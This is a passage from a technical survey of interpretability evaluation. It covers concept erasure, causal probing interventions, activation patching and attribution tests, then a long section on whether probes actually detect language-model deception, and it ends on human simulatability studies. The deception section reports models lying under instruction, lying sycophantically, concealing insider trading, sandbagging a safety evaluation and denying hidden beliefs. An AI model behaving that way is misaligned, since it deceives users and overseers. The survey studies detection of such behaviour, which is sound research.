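A gender probe could read the second number alone and always be right. But a common training objective prefers the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest case. The second number alone keeps every case at least 1 away from the boundary, while the slanted direction $w = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ keeps every case $\sqrt{2}$ away. Training therefore chooses the slanted direction. For the woman who is a nurse, $w \cdot h = \sqrt{2}$, and the projection gives

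$$h' = (1, 1) - \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 0)$$

The projection reduces the classifier's expected accuracy from 100% to 60%, because the classifier can now only guess for 80% of people. Someone using amnesic probing would conclude from this drop that the classifier had used gender.

Elazar and colleagues have a second control for such cases, but it would fail here. They give the erased label back to the model, retrain the layers above, and treat a full recovery of accuracy as evidence that the erasure removed only the intended information. In this example, gender and the projected activation together determine the profession perfectly, so accuracy would recover completely even though the erasure had destroyed information about profession.

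Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained classifiers. They trained each classifier on data in which the concept never varied, so that it could not learn to rely on the concept, then froze it and erased the concept with INLP. In one experiment, the concept was the presence of negation words and the task was to detect contradictions. Accuracy held up when the concept and task were uncorrelated, but fell to chance at every other level of correlation. A classifier trained this way might still react to negation, so for real text they had to assume that it ignored the concept. In synthetic text, they could change the concept directly in the input, and they found that stopping the erasure early sometimes left the classifier more sensitive to the concept than before.

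### Erasing less

*LEACE* (2023) answers part of this objection with a gentler erasure. It proves that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the property. Making the averages equal is therefore enough, and LEACE is the linear edit that does so with the smallest mean squared change. For a property with two values and activations that average zero, it is

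$$h' = h - \frac{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1} \sigma}\,\sigma$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\sigma$ is their covariance with the label. In the example, with a label of 1 for women and −1 for men, $\sigma$ is (0.6, 1.4), and the fraction comes out as 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. The last column of the table gives the result. The first number keeps its sign for everyone, so the classifier is still always right, and the test correctly finds no use of gender.

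But gender is still readable among people of the same profession, since women who are nurses now have a first number of 0.4 and men 1.6. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that no erasure can avoid this without destroying the task signal. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of nurses among women and men, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average activations of nurses and surgeons after the erasure. If women and men had equal averages within each profession, their overall averages would differ by

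$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0)$$

This is zero only if gender and profession are unrelated, or if nurses and surgeons have the same average, so that a linear classifier cannot tell them apart. He and colleagues study the privacy of shared image data, but the result also limits what causal tests can show. After LEACE, a network's later layers, which are not linear, could still use the gender information that remains within each profession. An unchanged output therefore does not prove that the network does not use the property.

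The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion about a real model. *LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and did the most damage at layer 11.

*LEACE* also erases part of speech at every layer of larger language models. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. An older method, SAL, raised it to 3.24, and *LEACE* points out that SAL alone would have overestimated the model's reliance on part of speech. LEACE's own figures could also be overestimates. In Pythia-6.9B, it raised the loss to 3.57, higher than the 2.66 achieved by predicting words from their frequencies alone. A model that had lost only grammatical information should still be able to use word frequencies, so some of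 the loss probably came from giving later layers activations unlike any that occurred in training.

### Moving an activation along a probe direction

Instead of erasing a property, an experimenter can give it a different value, for instance by reflecting the activation across the probe's boundary:

$$h' = h - 2(w \cdot h)\,w$$

If the model uses the property, its output should change as it would if the input had the other value of that property. With the slanted probe above, this test moves the representation of a woman who is a nurse from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), which represents a man who is a surgeon. The classifier changes its answer even though it never used gender, so a poor probe direction makes this test unreliable too.

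Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure how well an intervention does what it is meant to do. They train separate validation probes on fresh data in which the properties are uncorrelated, and run them on activations before and after the intervention. Completeness here is how closely the validation probe's prediction for the target property matches the intended one, and has nothing to do with attributions adding up:

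$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the probe's distribution over the property's values after the intervention, $P^*$ is the intended distribution, and $\delta$ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. For a change from singular to plural, $P^*$ puts all its probability on plural. For erasure, $P^*$ is uniform, and Canby and colleagues rescale the distance so that $c$ still runs from 0 to 1.

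Selectivity is how little the validation probe's prediction changes for a property that the intervention should leave alone (earlier probing work uses the same word for the gap between real and random labels):

$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})}{m}$$

where $m$ is the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, $2cs/(c+s)$. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. One that does nothing is perfectly selective, but if it also has zero completeness, its reliability is zero.

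One study tested six interventions on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. The interventions were meant to alter BERT's encoding of whether the subject is singular or plural without affecting its encoding of the number of the nearer noun, "keys". No method was reliable at every layer. Linear interventions worked better in later layers, and non-linear ones in early and middle layers. Erasing the property was far less reliable than changing it to another value. The more reliable interventions also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb.

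Canby and colleagues use these results to answer Kumar and colleagues, arguing that the earlier criticism was based only on linear erasure and on whether a model could be retrained to use the property afterwards. The first point is good, because the most serious faults were mostly those of erasure. The second does not fit Kumar and colleagues' main INLP experiments, which kept the classifier frozen.

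Judging probe-based interventions with more probes is somewhat circular. The non-linear interventions are adversarial attacks that make small changes to an activation until a probe's output changes, and such changes often fool other classifiers trained on similar data. A validation probe could therefore indicate a complete change that barely affects BERT's predictions. The larger effects on the verbs BERT predicts are evidence against this, at least for the interventions as a group. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M and reports perfect completeness for its own method, HDMI, but that score needs the same check against the model's behaviour.

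### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching takes an activation from one input, the donor, and inserts it while the model processes another, the recipient. If the donor's subject is plural, the recipient's is singular, and the model now assigns "are" a higher probability than "is", the swapped activation appears to carry the subject's number. This method needs no probe, and a whole activation taken from a real input is less likely to be out of distribution than an edited one. But researchers usually want to swap only the part of an activation that carries one property, which creates combinations that no input produced.

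Comparisons between swaps are complicated by the size of the change each one makes. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped a fixed group of sparse autoencoder latents in Llama, using two ways to compute their values. With the autoencoder's own values, the donor's answer won on 175 of 304 inputs. With the alternative values, scaled to make a change of equal length, it no longer won on 11 of those inputs but won on one new one. When the alternative values were instead scaled to match the overall shift in the model's output, the two methods agreed on every input. This agreement is partly expected, because the scaling uses the same outputs that are being compared. The experiment still shows that a swap near the threshold can succeed or fail because of its strength.

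Makelov and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic problem, in which a swap works through a dormant pathway. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second number, but it is 0 for every real input. The model must therefore get the subject's number by some other route. An experimenter now swaps only the component along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a plural donor at (1, 0) to a singular recipient at (−1, 0):

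$$(-1, 0) + \left(v \cdot (2, 0)\right) v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes to match the donor's grammar. The correlation came from the first number and the effect from the second, and the two are unconnected in normal operation. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model stores the subject's grammatical number along $v$ and uses it there. One check is to drop the part of $v$ that later layers ignore and repeat the swap. Here that leaves only the second number, which is 0 in both inputs, so the effect disappears.

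Wu and colleagues (2024) reply that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their swaps. This reply is a reason not to reject every direction with an ignored component. But the arithmetic above still holds, so a successful swap along a learned direction needs this kind of check.

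The risk grows when researchers search for the part to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activations such that swapping certain rotated coordinates changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if the learned map can be any invertible function, not only a rotation, then under mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm, an extreme case of non-identifiability. In one experiment, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for a task they could not do. Sutter and colleagues conclude that such tests are informative only if researchers also make an assumption about how networks encode information, for instance that they do so linearly. Researchers can also run the same search on a random network to see how much of the match remains.

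### Comparing methods on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) scores methods by intervening on five language models across four tasks. One half tests methods for finding circuits, the components and connections responsible for a behaviour. The best of these methods either estimated each component's effect from gradients or learned which components to keep. The other half tests methods for locating a variable from a known algorithm within an activation. DAS did best in this half, and sparse autoencoder latents did no better than individual neurons.

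DAS had an advantage because it trains on swaps much like the ones the benchmark scores, while a sparse autoencoder is trained without information about the task. Comparing the autoencoders with neurons is fairer, and the autoencoders did no better. Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the same benchmark. Entrants improved the circuit scores by combining methods, and one team improved the scores for locating variables, partly by using non-linear maps. Given Sutter and colleagues' result, gains from non-linear maps are hard to interpret without the same maps' scores on random networks.

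### Attributions to sparse autoencoder latents

Interventions can also test attributions made to a network's internal features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents at one of GPT-2's layers. They trained a linear probe and a small non-linear probe to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the latents, and used SHAP and other methods to attribute each probe's output. They then increased the activity of each of 116 latents and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table gives rank correlations between attribution scores and effects, first by size alone, then with signs included.

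| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weight of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, non-linear probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients, non-linear probe | 0.278 | −0.046 |

SHAP gave some indication of which latents mattered but none of the direction in which they pushed the output, while the linear probe's weights gave some indication of direction but none of importance. The two importance correlations for SHAP, the one for Integrated Gradients and the direction correlation for the probe weights remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When the analysis was repeated on ten random draws of 20 latents each, no individual test was significant after correction. Twenty latents are too few to detect correlations of this size, however, and for the linear probe the averages over the ten draws were similar to the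 original correlations (0.26 for SHAP's importance and 0.32 for the weights' direction).

The failure on direction has a simple explanation, at least for the linear probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each latent's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences, and for a linear probe this average is

$$w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \bar{x}'_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the latent's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ its average activity in those sentences and $\bar{x}'_j$ its average in 100 reference sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling noise, and its sign is close to random. Multiplying the weight by it throws away the direction that the weight had carried. Attributions for single sentences avoid this averaging. Among the latents active in a sentence, they had a correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effect of switching the latent off, compared with −0.31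 for the averages.

The importance result may partly reflect the scale of the latents' activity. Sampling noise is larger for latents whose activity varies more, and the experimenters pushed latents with higher typical activity harder. Both would raise the correlation even if the SHAP values did not reflect how the model uses the latents.

The attributions explained the probes, while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2, so SHAP could describe a probe perfectly and still fail this test if GPT-2 does not use the information the probe detects. For the non-linear probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than any of them correlated with the measured effects.

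In a final experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. SHAP's AUROC for picking out the latents whose activity had changed was 0.79 when they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", but 0.52, close to chance, when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They conclude that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence. Position could also account for the difference, because they read the latents only at the end of each sentence, where the added clause was, while the deleted word could have been anywhere.

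## Whether a probe detects the concept it is named for

Several research groups have trained probes to detect when a language model is lying. These probes are trained on activations labeled "honest" or "deceptive". A probe could predict these labels accurately on similar data without detecting deception, because other properties of the data may predict the labels equally well.

### Four properties of an instructed lie

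The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, since the capital is Canberra. A language model can produce it in quite different situations:

| Situation | The sentence is false | The model represents it as false | The model asserts what it represents as false | The prompt asks for a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that has the capital right obeys an instruction to lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
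| The same model says it to please a user | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same model translates it from French | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A model that has the capital wrong says it sincerely | Yes | No | No | No |

If a model answers "Canberra" despite an instruction to lie, only the property in the last column is present.

Papers on lie detection usually treat a model as believing what it represents as true, and define a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. Deception also includes misleading someone with true statements. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia could reply "Sydney is Australia's largest city" to suggest that the capital is Sydney. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore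 miss some deception.

Many training sets contrast true answers given under a prompt to be honest with false answers given under a prompt to lie. Every deceptive example then has all four properties and every honest example has none, so a probe could reach perfect accuracy by detecting any one of them, or a side effect of the prompt such as a change in tone.

### Levinstein and Herrmann's objections

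Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined two early probing methods. Azaria and Mitchell had trained a classifier on a language model's activations for sentences labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues had used no labels and looked for a direction in the activations along which a sentence and its negation get opposite values. Both methods failed to generalise in basic ways. For instance, classifiers trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones.

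Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that such methods are unlikely to work for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs. For example, a probe might detect whether most people accept a sentence instead of whether it is true. In a collection of well-known facts, the two properties almost always match, so the labels cannot separate them. Acceptance also reverses when a sentence is negated, so it meets the requirements of the method that uses no labels.

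The replies have mostly addressed the failures to generalise. Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the failure on negations by finding two directions, one for truth and one for whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while training on more than 40 datasets gave much more robust results. More varied data rule out more of the other properties a probe might be detecting, but datasets made up of well-known facts can't distinguish truth from popular acceptance, however many are used.

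Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the arguments against language models having beliefs rest on a philosophical mistake. They point out that a system may track the truth because doing so helps it achieve something else, and say that whether a given model does this is largely an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly defend the claim that language models represent the world against the objection that the models are trained only to predict the next word.

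### A probe trained to recognise an instruction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built a probe that several later studies use as a baseline. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Each training example combines a short factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. The experimenters insert the statement as the model's reply and record the activations on all but the last five tokens, where the statement turns out to be true or false. They then train a logistic regression on these activations to predict which instruction the model received.

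The probe's label is whether the prompt asks for dishonesty. Each statement appears with both an honest and a dishonest instruction, so the probe cannot use the statement's truth to predict the label. The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, which is evidence that it detects more than the wording of the instruction. But it also tends to flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, so it probably detects something broader than deception.

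The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate on the role-play dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC would not change, because it does not depend on a threshold.

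Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and no other factor explained more than 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the experimenters varied each factor, but they are consistent with Noël's finding that probes for test awareness change with the prompt.

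Natarajan and colleagues then looked for better instructions. The single probe that did best on a small validation set raised the mean AUROC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797. For a dataset of lies told under social pressure, for instance, the best probe used instructions about such lies. They present 0.797 as a ceiling because they chose these probes by the same scores they report, and some will have scored best by chance.

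### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench from lies generated by open-weight models, and found that existing detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) labels an answer a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right, which is some behavioural evidence of what it believes. This rule does not fit the whole benchmark, because models told some of the lies without being instructed to.

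*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four subsets of Liars' Bench. For each subset, the table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression probe about two thirds of the way through the network and that of a probe trained on half of the subset.

| Subset | What counts as a lie | Trained on other data | Trained on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
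| Convincing game | Following an instruction, the model persuades the user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | It denies knowing the user's gender, although other replies depend on it | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm pressure, multiple choice | In a harmful context, it contradicts an answer it gave elsewhere | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm pressure, open question | It denies hazardous knowledge that it has shown elsewhere | 0.13 | 0.95 |

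The probes in the last column read the activations after a follow-up question about deception, so the columns differ in more than training data.

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The probe may have learned to detect misbehaviour in general. It would then score the honest replies higher, because in this subset they admit to hazardous knowledge, while the lies look like harmless refusals.

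### Changes of style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie, and the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size. Kumar then asked the models to reply in eight styles, such as like a pirate, a robot or a child. The mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, slightly below chance, for the largest.

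Adding replies in four of the styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC on the other four to 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse. For the largest model, though, this experiment also used a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four test styles. So most of the recovery from 0.485 came with the change of layer, and the varied training added only 0.062.

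Even the recovered probe may not be detecting lies. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the right answer despite the instruction to lie. For the largest model, the original probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on successful lies and 0.998 on these failed ones. Kumar acknowledges that the probe looks like it is detecting the prompt. It could also be detecting an intention to deceive that the model did not carry out. The dataset cannot distinguish these explanations because every intention to deceive in it comes from a prompt.

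### Sycophancy and inverted expectations

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one kind generalised well to the others. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two further datasets of sycophantic and "expectation-inverted" lies.

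To collect sycophantic lies, the experimenters asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again as a user who claimed expertise and suggested an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. Some of these labels may be wrong, because the user's claim of expertise may have changed the model's belief.

In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements count as lies because they violate the user's expectation, though they are not lies by the usual definition. A probe that tracked only the truth of each statement would have an AUROC near 0 on these labels, and one that tracked agreement with the prompt would have an AUROC near 1. An AUROC of 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither consistently.

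### Models playing a character

A flat-earther who says that the Earth is flat is not lying, but it is less clear whether a language model playing a flat-earther is. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count the model's answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. They choose this definition for safety reasons, since users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would fail their test, even though it might be right by another definition.

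The dataset contains 8,916 responses from three models. Half the responses come from ordinary assistants and half from 15 characters, including a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. In one test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In another, the true and false answers both follow the same character's prompt. A third test compares a correct answer that breaks a formatting instruction with a wrong answer that follows it. The model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]".

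The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The first eight rows are earlier probes, and the last is von Klinski and colleagues' own.

| What the probe learned to separate | Own prompts | Shared prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
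| Honest and deceptive characters in short scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" after honest replies and lies (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| True and false statements, some of them against instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

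All four probes trained with different prompts for honest and deceptive examples lost accuracy under the shared prompt, and two fell below chance. The probes trained on statements or on replies to a constant prompt hardly changed. This is good evidence that several of the earlier probes relied on the prompt.

Nearly all the earlier probes were also badly wrong on "(13)" and "[11]", which suggests that they register disobedience as dishonesty. The one exception's success counts for little, because its scores are reversed on the characters' own prompts. The new probe's perfect score is unsurprising, since its training data included questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. Its score of 0.976 under the shared prompt is more impressive, because it was not trained on characters.

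### No single direction, or narrow training data

Some researchers conclude from such failures that models have no single direction for deception. Others attribute the failures to narrow training data. Two small examples show why the usual experiments do not settle which explanation is right. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and there are two kinds of lie, A and B.

| Network | Honest, A | Lie, A | Honest, B | Lie, B |
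|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common signal | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| Separate signals | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

In the network with one common signal, a probe trained on A to maximize the margin between the classes uses the direction (1, 2). On B it gives honest replies a score of $1 - 4 = -3$ and lies a score of 3, so its AUROC is 0. Yet the first number alone separates honest replies from both kinds of lies. Poor transfer therefore does not show that a common signal is missing.

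In the network with separate signals, a probe trained on both kinds of lie finds the direction (1, 1), which classifies everything correctly even though the two kinds have no signal in common. One of Ying and colleagues' main results is that a probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one, but such a probe could succeed without a signal common to all the datasets. They interpret the result as evidence of a general truth direction, though they suggest that this direction may be a sum of specific ones. In their causal tests, the general direction slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers, while most of the specific directions improved it.

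Ying and colleagues also found that transfer from one dataset to another depends on how similar the two probes' directions, $w_A$ and $w_B$, are by this measure:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. It predicted AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on that dataset is almost always right, a probe whose scores correlate with it will do well too. The close fit is therefore to be expected, and it does not explain why the directions differ.

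Kumar rejects the single-direction hypothesis partly because the AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.80 when the probe could use only one dimension. But that dimension was the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, and it need not best separate lies from honest replies. The full probe, a logistic regression, also scores activations along a single direction, and its AUROC was at least 0.998. Kumar's stronger evidence is the poor transfer between kinds of deception, but the network with one common signal could also produce this.

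A better test is to try a probe on a kind of lie that was absent from its training. The new probe of von Klinski and colleagues passed such a test when it was trained on elementary facts and tested on characters, so narrow training data probably explain much of the earlier failure on factual falsehoods. But variety alone is not enough. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on more varied pairs of instructions, its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The data that helped were those in which telling the truth and obeying the instruction required different replies.

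The evidence for a single direction that covers every kind of deception is much weaker. The probes that work well on sycophancy had sycophantic lies in their training data. The new probe was tested only on short factual claims, and von Klinski and colleagues warn that it might fail because of confounders they have not identified.

### The labels an adequate test would need

An adequate test would label the four properties separately and include enough cases in which they differ. It would need sincere mistakes, true answers given despite an instruction to lie, quotations and fiction, and lies that no prompt requested. Honest and deceptive replies should answer the same prompts and cover the same range of styles. A test of deception, as opposed to lying, would also need true but misleading statements and a label for the model's goal. The training data should leave out some kinds of lie.

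With enough care, experimenters can obtain most of these labels, because they know what the prompt says and can check facts. But the labels can still be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a language model review the multiple-choice part of Liars' Bench that puts models under pressure to do harm. Its judgments differed from the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies. If the reviewing model was right, many of the supposed lies were correct answers.

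Labelling what a model believes is harder. The usual method is to ask the same question under a neutral prompt and treat the answer as the model's belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that a prompt can change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts itself across two prompts may be sincere both times. It is also unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only a reflex, with no view about what Alice will believe.

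Asking the model about itself is not a reliable alternative. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, which many of these studies use, about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, and 17.5–20% of its answers were false admissions.

Indirect behaviour gives better evidence of whether a model holds a belief. Cooney and colleagues trained models to act on a hidden belief about the user's gender and to deny holding it when asked. They asked the models for translations into French, where the form of "I went" depends on the speaker's gender. Across such tests, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the hidden belief 78% of the time. This suggests that they had learned more than a fixed denial, but it does not prove that the belief was active during each denial.

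The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 on 13 models with hidden behaviours, compared with 0.85 on lies told under instruction. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still carried some information that was lost when the threshold was applied.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are partly circular. Labeling a reply as a lie requires showing that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some method can expose. They kept a reply only if the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The best detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, was another language model that read the same reasoning.

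## Whether explanations help people

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) argue in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that an explanation must be usable as well as faithful. Their example is a printout of every weight in a network, which would be perfectly faithful but which nobody could use. Another standard is therefore whether people do a task better with an explanation than without it. The results depend heavily on the task, which in published studies ranges from guessing a model's output to deciding whether to block a payment.

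### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Application-grounded evaluation studies real users doing their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, often without special training, but gives them a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally-grounded evaluation, which includes deletion and insertion tests, uses no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy for their quality.

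Proxies are inexpensive, but a researcher who relies on one assumes it tracks something people need. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend them mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated. They leave open which proxies suit which real tasks. For studies of real tasks, they suggest a demanding baseline, namely how much explanations written by people help other people do the same task.

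### Predicting the model's output

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and predicts the output with the help of explanations. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input.

A forward test is nearly worthless if participants see explanations for the inputs whose outputs they must predict, because many explanations give away the answer. LIME's usual display, for example, includes the predicted probability, so a participant could copy the answer without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by never explaining the test inputs. Participants first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations, and predicted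 the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made predictions for the same new inputs again. The difference in accuracy between the two rounds measures how much the explanations helped.

In the counterfactual test, the explanation was for the original input, whose output participants could already see. Half of the altered inputs kept the original prediction, so a participant who always assumed the prediction stayed the same would be right only half the time. Both tests also used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions for each class, so that participants couldn't do well just by working out the true label and assuming the model had got it right.

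The experiment used sentences from film reviews and census records. For the census records, a network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses. Without explanations, they predicted the model's output correctly 63% of the time on the film reviews and 71% on the census data. LIME raised their accuracy on the census data by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). A model that classifies inputs by their similarity to stored examples, and shows the most similar one, raised the students' accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. None of the other improvements was statistically significant, including those from a display that combined four kinds of explanation.

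Even the two successes are weak evidence. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, formed by grouping the same responses in two ways, and the p-values of 0.014 and 0.032 would not remain significant after a standard correction for 20 comparisons. The intervals are also wide, so some of the other methods may have helped without the experiment detecting it.

One test item shows how a reasonable-looking explanation can fail. The network rated a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, but its prediction became negative when "bittersweet" was changed to "teary" and two other words were changed. One method explained the original prediction with a rule that applied whenever "bittersweet" was present, which gave no guidance once the word was removed. LIME gave each of the five words in its explanation a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, which suggested that changing these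 words would make little difference. Only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct after participants had seen an explanation.

Newer studies apply simulation tests to explanations that language models write themselves. Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) found that such explanations helped more on tasks that require skill than on those that require knowledge, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares these self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors, and notes that simulatability then becomes a special case of faithfulness in which only certain readers need to be able to predict the output.

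Replacing human participants with language models makes the tests much cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these simulators can make predictions without using the explanations. A language model asked to predict another model's answer could, for instance, answer the question itself and give that answer as its prediction. It would then score well regardless of the explanation. Hase and Bansal's precautions would reveal this, since such a simulator would do equally well without explanations and would fail on questions that the other model got wrong.

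### Learning a model's rule from heat maps

Colin and colleagues ran a larger forward test with images. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 for each condition. In each of three rounds, participants saw five training images with the model's predictions, then had to guess its predictions for seven new images. Explanations appeared only during training. Each person saw only one kind of explanation or none, because someone who does the task first without explanations and then with them may improve through practice alone.

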